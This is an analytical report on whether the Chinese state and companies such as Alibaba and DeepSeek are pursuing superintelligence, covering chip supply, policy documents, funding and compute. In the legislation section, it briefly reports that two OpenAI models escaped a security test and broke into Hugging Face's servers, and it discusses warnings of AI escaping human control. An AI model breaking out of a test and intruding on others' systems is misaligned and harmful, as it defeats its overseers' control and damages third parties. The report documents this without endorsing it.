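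Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how little of this electricity AI uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and the power demand of its computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the AI chips that ChinaTalk estimates are in China would need less than 4 gigawatts, about 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Cooling would add to this, and much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which don't run all the time. Even so, electricity is unlikely to hold back Chinese AI soon. China has enough power to run large numbers of inefficient chips, but it has to make or buy them first. Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

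### Is scarcity restraining China?

Chinese developers say that compute holds them back. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 paper on V3.2. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse weak models or win state support, but market evidence also suggests one. Kok and colleagues reported that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

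Domestic chips have made some progress, but running a finished model is much easier than training a frontier one. When DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported a new SenseTime model on the day of its release.

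The shortage clearly prevents China from having several companies that can each train, experiment and serve users on an American scale, but it may not prevent a single national attempt at superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million, so a government that took control of all of them could in theory match one leading American company. But the chips belong to many owners, run different software and sit in different places, and seizing them would disrupt the services that Chinese companies sell. Such a programme would be slow and expensive, but the number of chips does not rule it out.

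Beijing does not seem to be trying to build superintelligence as soon as possible, because it has held up imports of chips that would help. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government urged companies to use domestic chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so this shipment had roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

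McGuire explains China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 differently, as almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. That explanation fits the H200 less well, since it was the most powerful AI chip Washington had approved for China. AI Central says Beijing wanted to direct demand to domestic suppliers, which seems more likely. That motive counts against a sprint to superintelligence, but not against a long-term plan to build it on Chinese chips.

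Brookings attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to necessity and partly to state policy, which supports AI in manufacturing, health care and other sectors. Those policies might well continue even if chips became plentiful. But the projected growth in overseas rental suggests that Chinese companies would use far more compute if they could get it. They might use it for larger training runs, but they would also need much of it to serve more customers.

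Even on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, China's own factories will not make chips plentiful before 2030. If a shortage of chips is restraining China, that limit could ease sooner only if China imported chips, rented computing capacity or decided to concentrate the chips it already has.

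## Is the Chinese state pursuing superintelligence?

The Chinese government funds research towards AGI, but it has announced no plan to build superintelligence, and outsiders have found little sign of a crash programme to build either. Analysts who read the same official documents disagree about how much AGI matters to Beijing, partly over an ambiguous Chinese phrase and partly over whether a government that wants AI used everywhere can also be trying hard to build the most advanced systems.

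### The Chinese term

The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 combines 通用, "general" or "in common use", with 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". It can mean AGI, but it can also describe any system that handles many tasks, such as a chatbot, unlike one that only recognises faces.

In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for the development of 通用人工智能. This is one of the main pieces of evidence that China is pursuing AGI, but the phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk published a dialogue in 2025 between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who does not. The Skeptic points out that the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained the phrase a couple of months after the Politburo used it. Its article contrasted single-purpose AI with multi-purpose AI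 and made no claim about AI that could outthink humans. The Believer replies that everyone was talking about AGI at the time, so the leaders must have discussed human-level AI too. They may well have, but lower officials had to act on the published explanation.

Chinese has separate terms for superintelligence. Fudan University used 超级智能 in the title of a July 2026 ethics report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), and People's Daily has used 超级人工智能. Chinese planners could therefore name superintelligence as a goal without using the ambiguous phrase.

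### The 2017 plan

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council, set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, none of which mentions AGI. China was to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

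The ambiguous phrase does appear in a list of basic research topics. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates the item as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The translation published by Stanford's DigiChina project has "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which sounds more like shared tools than a human-level machine. The item is one of several under big data, which is one of eight research fields.

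Jamestown, a think tank in Washington, treats this as proof that AGI was a core research target from the start, but also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term. The consultancy Trivium China called the March 2026 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI (*15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda*, 2026). That is correct only if the 2017 item meant something other than AGI or was too minor to count as consequential.

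In its 2017 plan, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to have a first-mover advantage. It also hoped for combined human and machine systems whose learning would match or exceed human intelligence. The plan is therefore good evidence that China wanted to lead the world in AI, but weak evidence that it wanted to build AGI.

### AI Plus

The government's main AI policy since then has been AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council did not say what these are percentages of, so it will be difficult to tell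 whether China has met the targets.

The English translation never mentions AGI. The State Council did promise support for research into new model designs, for "multi-path technology exploration" and for very large computing clusters. A laboratory trying to build AGI could benefit from all of these, but the document has no target for what the best Chinese models should be able to do.

Local governments have copied the adoption targets. In July 2026 the city of Chongqing included the 90% figure in its AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (重庆市人民政府, 2026), along with a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industries. Officials there now have a much stronger reason to put agents in offices and factories than to spend money on a frontier model.

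### The Five-Year Plan

AGI reached the top level of Chinese planning in March 2026, in the draft Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) gives an English version, in which China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The same sentence encourages innovation in AI agents, swarm intelligence and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world).

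Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI" in a forum of specialists, DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). She notes that the government's work report, which came out on the same day and sets priorities for the year, did not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but not urgent. The wording supports her, since the government wants "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and other technologies that China has to import, which is much stronger than exploring paths.

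Costigan thought this sentence was as close as the plan came to AGI. However, the plan's list of brain science projects also includes building a brain-inspired general intelligence system. That aim is more concrete, though it appears among medical and scientific projects and has no deadline.

AI in general has become far more important to Chinese planners. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

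### The case that there is no state bid

ChinaTalk judged that its Skeptic had the stronger case, mainly because China had spent little on AGI and had spread the money widely. An AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan received only about $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's statement in 2023, the industry ministry did make AGI a funding priority, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. But the projects it described were for data centres with 1,024 chips, about 1% the size of the largest American clusters at the time.

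The Believer's best counterexample is a programme that the state-owned Bank of China announced in January 2025, worth 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The money also covers robots, new materials and biological manufacturing, so only part of it could go towards AGI. By comparison, Stargate, the American data-centre project, was meant to spend $100 billion a year on computing. These figures are from early 2025, and American spending has since grown enormously.

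China has a national programme to pool compute, which Kendra Schaefer of Trivium told DigiChina is meant to waste fewer chips. A national network sends jobs to data centres with spare capacity, while the central government stops cities from building data centres nobody needs. This helps many users share scattered chips, whereas a frontier training run needs a great many chips working closely together. The Five-Year Plan also covers very large clusters, which are more relevant to AGI, but so far the government has committed only to studying them.

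Chinese leaders also talk about AI mainly as something to use. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, the official message was to keep AI "application-oriented" (Rinehart, 2025, *China's AI Strategy*). In *Governing AI before it governs us*, Jia and Wang (2026), two contributors to the state-run newspaper China Daily, wrote that AI might become as indispensable as electricity. If AI resembles electricity, a country gains most by using it widely and loses little by getting it second, whereas coming second could be disastrous if AI is a decisive weapon. China's support for open-weight models fits the electricity view better, because a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would probably not encourage its companies to give their best models away.

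Jia and Wang were writing an opinion article, though, and the government does not think of AI only as something like electricity. The 2017 plan also includes national defence. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in People's Daily that AI was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI.

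The Skeptic also argues that China has been willing to slow AI down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public. The delay shows that the party values control over quick releases, but it is weak evidence about AGI research, since a company can train better models while it waits.

### The case that AGI is central

Jamestown argues that Beijing wants both wide use of AI, for economic growth and political support, and breakthroughs at the frontier, to free China from dependence on foreign technology. It argues that these goals support each other. If this is right, the adoption targets are not evidence against an interest in AGI. The United States also wants both, so there is no reason to think that China must choose between them.

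Evidence from the Politburo session that Rinehart cites can easily support either side. Jamestown quotes Xi telling the same meeting to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI and asking for advances in basic theory as well as applications.

Jamestown's most concrete evidence comes from local governments and research institutes:

- Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans.
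- In 2023 Beijing published measures to pool compute from several cloud providers, create open training data and look for new paths to AGI.
- Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and in late 2023 co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies.
- Shanghai began a programme in April 2025 that divides AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

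ChinaTalk's Believer adds Guangdong to the list. The Skeptic accepts that these were the first policies aimed specifically at general-purpose AI, but says their details are mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. This is a fair criticism of Anhui's competition, which was for applications. BIGAI is harder to dismiss, because its mission is clearly about human-level intelligence.

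Jamestown is less convincing when it treats AI Plus as an AGI policy. It counts the spread of agents and smart devices as "applied AGI", but a country could reach 90% adoption with existing models. It also treats a statement about superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the party thinks.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agrees that China is ahead in putting AI to use, but says that the country has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. According to CSET, China is funding several approaches at once, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and embodied AI. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI, because a machine acting in the real world never runs out of new data. They therefore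 see putting AI into robots and cities as a way to pursue AGI.

If they are right, the lack of giant computing clusters is weaker evidence than the Skeptic thinks, since these approaches may need less compute. But the approaches have a poor record so far. As the Skeptic says, AI researchers have proposed many routes to AGI that did not work. The most capable systems today are still large models trained on huge amounts of compute.

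CSET defines AGI as AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in every domain, which is close to what others call superintelligence. By that definition, the Chinese state is already sponsoring some work towards superintelligence. But CSET's evidence is about lines of research. A race would also need large budgets, deadlines and a belief that AGI is only years away, and ChinaTalk looked for these and did not find them. Both can be right, because China pursues AGI as one of many long-term scientific goals and has no visible programme to get there first. American officials therefore have good grounds to say that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but much weaker grounds to say that it is racing to superintelligence.

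### New evidence from late 2026

#### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict running certain models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through research papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

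The draft shows that Beijing now thinks it has AI worth protecting, which suggests competition. But a government rushing to build superintelligence would worry most about its companies publishing their methods and giving away their models, and the draft largely doesn't restrict either. Removing the exemption for open-source technology from the final version would be a much stronger sign of a race.

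#### Legislation

In early November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). This points to caution, though not to a sudden change of course. In the AI Plus document, the State Council had already promised to work on AI legislation and put the same agency in charge of coordinating the programme. An agency responsible for spreading AI has good reason to want rules that make people trust the technology. Such rules could make AI products safer without slowing research on more powerful models.

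#### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, it might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese term translated as "intelligence explosion" is again open to interpretation, and some readers understood it as a looser "intelligence burst".

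The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan spent more time on deepfakes, cyberattacks, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the lack of common rules. However, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so the editors were not trying to hide it. It also fits with other official statements. Beijing's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that worried American researchers.

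Qing Yuan did not call for a slowdown. A companion article, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), summarised the proposed remedies. It said that governments should leave industry room to experiment, set red lines that nobody may cross, and always keep humans in control. Countries should first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, it said, such as disaster relief and public health.

An earlier commentary on the same website was more explicit. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) called loss of control a real risk in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, but wrote that the answer was to govern AI faster, and certainly not to stop developing it. The AI researcher Zeng Yi went further in a dialogue on superintelligence published by People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), saying it would be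 better to slow down slightly and build firm foundations for safety. Publication in a party newspaper suggests that the leadership tolerates this view, but does not show that the leadership shares it.

The *Qiushi* essay is evidence of caution, but it also weakens the Skeptic's argument, which rested partly on doubt that senior Chinese officials took transformative AI seriously. As the Believer pointed out, people who do not expect such AI have no reason to fear that it will destroy humanity. Officials who do expect an intelligence explosion have a reason to prevent one, but they may also want to stop a rival from getting there first. The essay also served China's diplomacy. Qing Yuan criticised certain countries for imposing round after round of unilateral export controls, only a month after China had proposed its own.

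### What public documents cannot show

A secret programme to build superintelligence would not appear in the Five-Year Plan. If Beijing would publish the same documents whether or not such a programme existed, they are not evidence either way. China has run secret crash programmes before, including the one that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. ChinaTalk found that Xi sometimes praises this kind of national mobilisation in general terms but has not applied it to AGI.

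Public documents can also make the state look more ambitious than it is. When AGI is fashionable, a city or ministry may put the term in the title of a programme it already wanted. Published plans are most reliable as evidence of policy the state pursues openly, because thousands of officials have to read them and carry them out.

China could hide a small programme more easily than a large one. Outsiders would soon notice one on OpenAI's scale, because it would take almost every AI chip in the country. A programme with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 6% of the chips in China. If it used as much power per H100-equivalent as Huawei's data centre in Horinger, its computing equipment would draw about 210 megawatts. A site of that size would be visible in satellite images, but it would probably look like an ordinary commercial data centre.

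Such a programme would have only about 6% of OpenAI's compute, so it would probably struggle to reach superintelligence first. In general, the easier a programme is to hide, the less likely it is to get there first. It could still save some effort by starting from the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, and it might succeed if its researchers found a far more efficient method.

### Signs of a secret programme

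ChinaTalk suggested that a sudden centralisation of resources and a change of tone in public statements could together signal that China had started to race. More specific signs are possible, but each could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What outsiders might notice | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The state requisitions chips | Cloud companies ration customers or cancel projects without explanation | US export controls have made the shortage worse |
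| The state restricts publication | Several leading laboratories stop releasing models and technical reports at about the same time | Companies want to protect profitable methods |
| Researchers move to closed sites | Well-known scientists stop publishing, travelling and appearing at conferences | They have joined a company or ordinary military research |
| The state imports chips for one user | Beijing admits large numbers of foreign chips, but few reach commercial companies | A state-owned cloud provider is expanding |

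Several of these signs together would be much stronger evidence than any one alone. If only one company stopped publishing its models, the reason would probably be commercial, since Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to keep their models closed. A government order would be the more likely cause if rival companies all stopped in the same month and their best researchers disappeared from public view.

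Researchers' movements are hard to track from outside, but chips and publications are easier to check, and so far both are evidence against a crash programme. Beijing held back Nvidia H200s that such a programme could have used. Most of China's leading models are still open-weight, and Brookings notes that Chinese laboratories still publish technical reports with innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine.

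## Are Chinese companies pursuing superintelligence?

Alibaba says its final goal is superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder says he is building AGI and wants each of his models to help make the next one. The heads of Zhipu and Moonshot have announced similar ambitions, but all four companies have far less money and computing power than their American rivals. The Chinese state invests in some of them and limits where their researchers can travel, but it does not seem to have told any of them to build superintelligence.

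### Alibaba

Alibaba, which began in online shopping, now runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and makes the Qwen models, many of them open-weight. In early 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company's ultimate goal was AGI, ChinaTalk reported. He argued that because wages make up about half of the world's GDP, AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

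Wu set a higher goal in a speech that September, published in English in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. He said that AGI was only a beginning and that AI would advance to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass human intelligence and improve itself. The Jamestown Foundation quotes him calling ASI the "ultimate goal".

Wu described three stages of AI development. First, models learn from what humans have written. Next, they use tools and write software to achieve goals people set, which he thought was already happening. Finally, they improve themselves. For that, he thought, they would need raw data from the physical world, such as everything a car's sensors record instead of a survey of its drivers. They would also have to build their own training systems and redesign their own architecture.

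In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Large companies had avoided grand visions since 2020, when the authorities halted the listing of Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant, after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's regulators. ChinaTalk, introducing the essay, judged Wu sincere but thought the stock market was a bigger factor, because investors were rewarding companies that promised to spend heavily on AI. Seven months before the speech, Alibaba had announced its plan to invest 380 billion yuan, so superintelligence may have been a new description of spending it had already decided on.

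A year later Wu talked more about selling AI. 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) contrasted his earlier emphasis on ASI with his new theme, intelligence as a mass-produced commodity. But Wu still aimed for superintelligence. In *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, 李 (2026) reported that he named recursive self-improvement as the path to it. Alibaba was training Qwen 4 and planned later versions with 5 to 10 trillion parameters to move "towards ASI".

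### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which announced in April 2023 that it would "explore the essence of AGI", according to Fortune (2025). The fund set up DeepSeek a month later under its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In interviews Liang called AGI the company's goal, and The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) noted that DeepSeek seemed to put that goal ahead of business by giving its technology away.

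The fullest account of Liang Wenfeng's views comes from a four-hour meeting with investors in 2026. The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates part of an unofficial record. Liang has not confirmed the record, but it is probably broadly genuine. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relayed a report on it by the state-owned outlet Yicai. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because the leak had frustrated Liang.

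According to the transcript, the first purpose of a DeepSeek model is to help the company build the next one faster. Liang saw no limit yet to what larger language models could do, and he thought AI could go beyond existing human knowledge. He did not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he thought progress could speed up once AI helped with the research.

Liang also runs the company in keeping with these words. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says that he once considered shutting down DeepSeek's consumer products and that researchers can spend half their time on their own projects. Wu's speech contradicts the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Liang's vocabulary fits that impression, though he plainly expects AI to surpass people in some respects.

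### Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has said that the company is doing AGI research "around superintelligence and superalignment" and aims to lead the world. Superalignment means keeping AI under control when it is more capable than the people supervising it, so Zhipu has acknowledged the main danger of what it wants to build. Its GLM-5.3 is among the strongest open-weight models. The company is listed in Hong Kong and has begun the process of listing in mainland China.

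Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". ChinaTalk collected his statement in early 2025. Not every Chinese executive agreed at the time. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the best models were far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

It is harder to tell whether ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is pursuing superintelligence. Brookings names Liang and Wu, but nobody from ByteDance, as exceptions to a general reticence about AGI in China. ByteDance's best-known AI work is in products. Its Doubao assistant operates apps by itself on a phone launched with ZTE, and the company also sells AI office software. However, ByteDance probably has much more compute than DeepSeek. Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei had sold more chips to "bigger internet companies", which ChinaTalk took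 to mean ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. ByteDance could therefore pursue AGI more easily than several companies that talk about it more.

### Comparing ambitions with resources

Chinese companies can now raise much more money than they could when most of these statements were made. In early 2025 ChinaTalk found no major Chinese AI start-up valued above $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. By October 2026 Moonshot was valued at about $50 billion, according to *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026). DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7 billion) in its first round. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the company had then completed a second round twice that size.

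DeepSeek's second funding round valued the company at about 500 billion yuan ($75 billion) before the new investment. Forecasts of Anthropic's value at its planned listing ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, at least 20 times as much. OpenAI was trying to raise about $30 billion in one round, more than DeepSeek had raised in total.

Chinese companies also earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Liang hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. A company with little revenue has to keep persuading investors to pay for research. Liang is unusually well protected from investor pressure because he supplied about 40% of the first funding round himself.

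DeepSeek also has little compute. Huawei allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips. Even if each one matched an Nvidia H100, together they would provide about 1% of the compute Epoch AI thinks OpenAI uses. DeepSeek has other chips, and Liang reportedly said it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", but these are unlikely to make up the difference.

Alibaba comes closest to American spending. Its capital expenditure reached about 67.7 billion yuan, or $10 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, 75% more than a year earlier. At that pace, it would spend roughly twice what it originally planned, and about a quarter of the average that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on AI. Alibaba's figure may include investment outside AI, which would make the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

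In September 2026 Alibaba also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作* puts its current capacity at 4 to 6 gigawatts and Microsoft's 2032 target at 38 gigawatts. 叶 (2026), in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*, reported that Goldman Sachs expected Alibaba to spend between 209 and 260 billion yuan a year through its 2029 financial year, slightly below the pace of the second quarter. If Goldman is right, Alibaba will keep building on a large scale but will not be trying to match the largest American companies.

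### Are Chinese companies automating AI research?

Many researchers expect superintelligence to come from AI that does AI research, and Alibaba says it has begun using AI this way. Alibaba (2026) announced in September that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent a month improving itself in fully automated runs. The model designed the training process, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. It completed 33 cycles, and its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45.

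According to 李, the new score put Qwen3.8-Max ahead of every other Chinese model. The model also adapted software to a chip it had not seen before, which made a new Qwen model run nearly twice as fast. In another test, it worked on a chip design for more than 60 hours and reduced the circuit's area by 42%. AI that gets more computing out of each chip would help relieve China's chip shortage as well as improve the models.

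Alibaba attributed the higher score to a combination of self-improvement and other training methods, but did not say how much each contributed. It also did not compare the result with what its engineers could have achieved in a month with the same chips. The model improved an existing system rather than designing a successor. The experiment shows that Alibaba can automate a substantial part of the work, but not that each cycle speeds up the next, as an intelligence explosion would require.

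DeepSeek has the same aim but described less automation of its research. Liang said AI was already very useful in the company's research, though only alongside people. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which is slow manual work. Liang wants to solve "continual learning" first, so that a model keeps learning after its initial training. He expected this to make general intelligence much easier to achieve, but admitted nobody had found a method that worked.

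### Rival routes to AGI

Liang and Wu disagree about how much AI must learn from the physical world. Liang wants software to improve software first and expects robots to come last. ChinaTalk reports that he considers world models, which learn to simulate physical surroundings, "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence. Wu thinks AI cannot surpass humans without direct access to physical data.

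Other Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI needs a body in the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed institute BIGAI, partly shares this view, but he stressed values and cognition more than robots in an interview with Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*. He said a general AI must handle unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and act on its own values. BIGAI's test for such systems borrows from tests of infant development.

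Zhu wants AI that learns "big tasks" from "small data", and he rejects the idea that compute alone decides who reaches general AI. He says American companies benefit from that idea because it discourages other countries and draws investment to the United States. That may be true, but his own view also suits a country with too few chips and an institute that depends on state support.

These routes would be dangerous in different ways:

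- **Software improving software.** Liang's route could be the fastest and the hardest for outsiders to notice, because the main steps would happen inside a company's computers. It is also the closest to the intelligence explosion that *Qiushi* warned about. ChinaTalk found that the dangers of AGI never came up in his four-hour meeting.
- **Learning from use.** Wu imagines models that adjust themselves after every interaction. A safety test before release would soon be out of date, and the model would by then have connections to factories, vehicles and businesses.
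- **Learning through a body.** Robots take time to build and to gather experience, so progress would probably be slower and easier to observe. But a system that controls machines can do physical harm, and one that chooses its own tasks would be hard to correct if its values were wrong.

The routes could also merge. Liang expects AGI with a body to build the next robot. An early lead in robotics would then matter most after someone had succeeded with software.

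### How the state and the companies influence each other

Beijing has several ways to influence these companies, starting with the licences they need to offer generative AI to the public.

The state is also an investor. Only the national AI investment fund bought voting shares directly in DeepSeek's first round. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and other companies invested through a partnership that Liang controls, and *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (字母榜, 2026) reports that they received no votes. Liang still owned about 78% of the company, so the fund did not gain control. His remark that the government "won't give me a single cent" is therefore not literally true, but ChinaTalk thinks he meant that the state would not rescue DeepSeek if it failed.

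In June 2026 the Shanghai stock exchange made it easier for developers of large models to list before they earn a profit. To qualify, they must have at least one model in wide use and either show advanced technology or lead a national AI project. A company can meet these conditions without seeking AGI, but the rules suit a founder who puts research before profit.

Political pressure also affects the choice of chips. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese suppliers, and that larger competitors needed those chips more. Training on less mature hardware can slow a company down, so this policy puts independence from the United States ahead of reaching AGI as quickly as possible.

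The travel limits are newer. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. By September, some executives' spouses and children needed approval too, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that China also began enforcing exit bans that month on people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security.

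Officials became more worried about losing talent after Meta bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). The travel limits show that Beijing regards these researchers as strategic assets. They also make a secret programme harder to detect, because a scientist who stops appearing at foreign conferences may have been unable to get permission to travel.

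AI companies' influence on the Chinese government is less visible than the government's influence on them. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 to discuss the government's annual work report. The report promoted wide use of large models, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic concluded that if Liang had asked for a push towards AGI, he had failed. But AI companies do have access to the people who distribute state money, as Zhipu's chief executive helped to chair the launch of the Bank of China's trillion-yuan AI programme.

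### Could a company pursue superintelligence without state approval?

No Chinese company could keep up a large, open effort to build superintelligence if the Chinese government were determined to stop it. Officials could block its listing, refuse to license its products or cut off its chips. They stopped Ant's listing and Meta's purchase, which shows that they will accept heavy commercial losses to get their way.

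Small experiments would be easier to hide. Liang said that exploratory work on continual learning needed ideas more than chips, and officials might not recognise its importance until it succeeded. A company would still need a great deal of compute to turn such a discovery into a superintelligent system, and the state would probably know about the work by then.

These companies are more likely to have the state's consent than to be defying it. Wu announced his goal at a public conference, and the state fund invested in DeepSeek even though Liang was putting AGI before profit. But the state has other reasons to support these companies, including cheap AI for industry and software that runs on Chinese chips. It could welcome their current models without having decided whether to let them build far more powerful systems.

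### Company ambitions and a national race

Chinese companies duplicate one another's work, which is strong evidence against Jamestown's argument that the state and the companies form a single state-directed project. Liang told investors that China had far too many companies building foundation models, compared with perhaps three in the United States, and that spreading resources so thinly was wasteful. He expected competition to leave three or four. A government racing to superintelligence would have good reason to combine the companies' chips and researchers now, instead of waiting for a price war to consolidate the industry.

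An American official can therefore cite Wu or Liang as evidence that some Chinese companies share the ambitions of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Beijing tolerates and partly finances them, but not as evidence of a national plan. Those ambitions could quickly become a national plan, however, because if Beijing decided to race, it would already have companies with capable models, experienced researchers and leaders who want to build AGI.

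## What are other countries building, and does Washington respond to them?

No government outside the United States and China appears to be trying to build superintelligence first. Most that spend heavily on AI want models in their own languages, computing centres within their borders and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Washington often responds to these countries, but mainly because they buy chips, host data centres, make equipment the AI industry needs and write rules that American companies must obey.

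### The programmes

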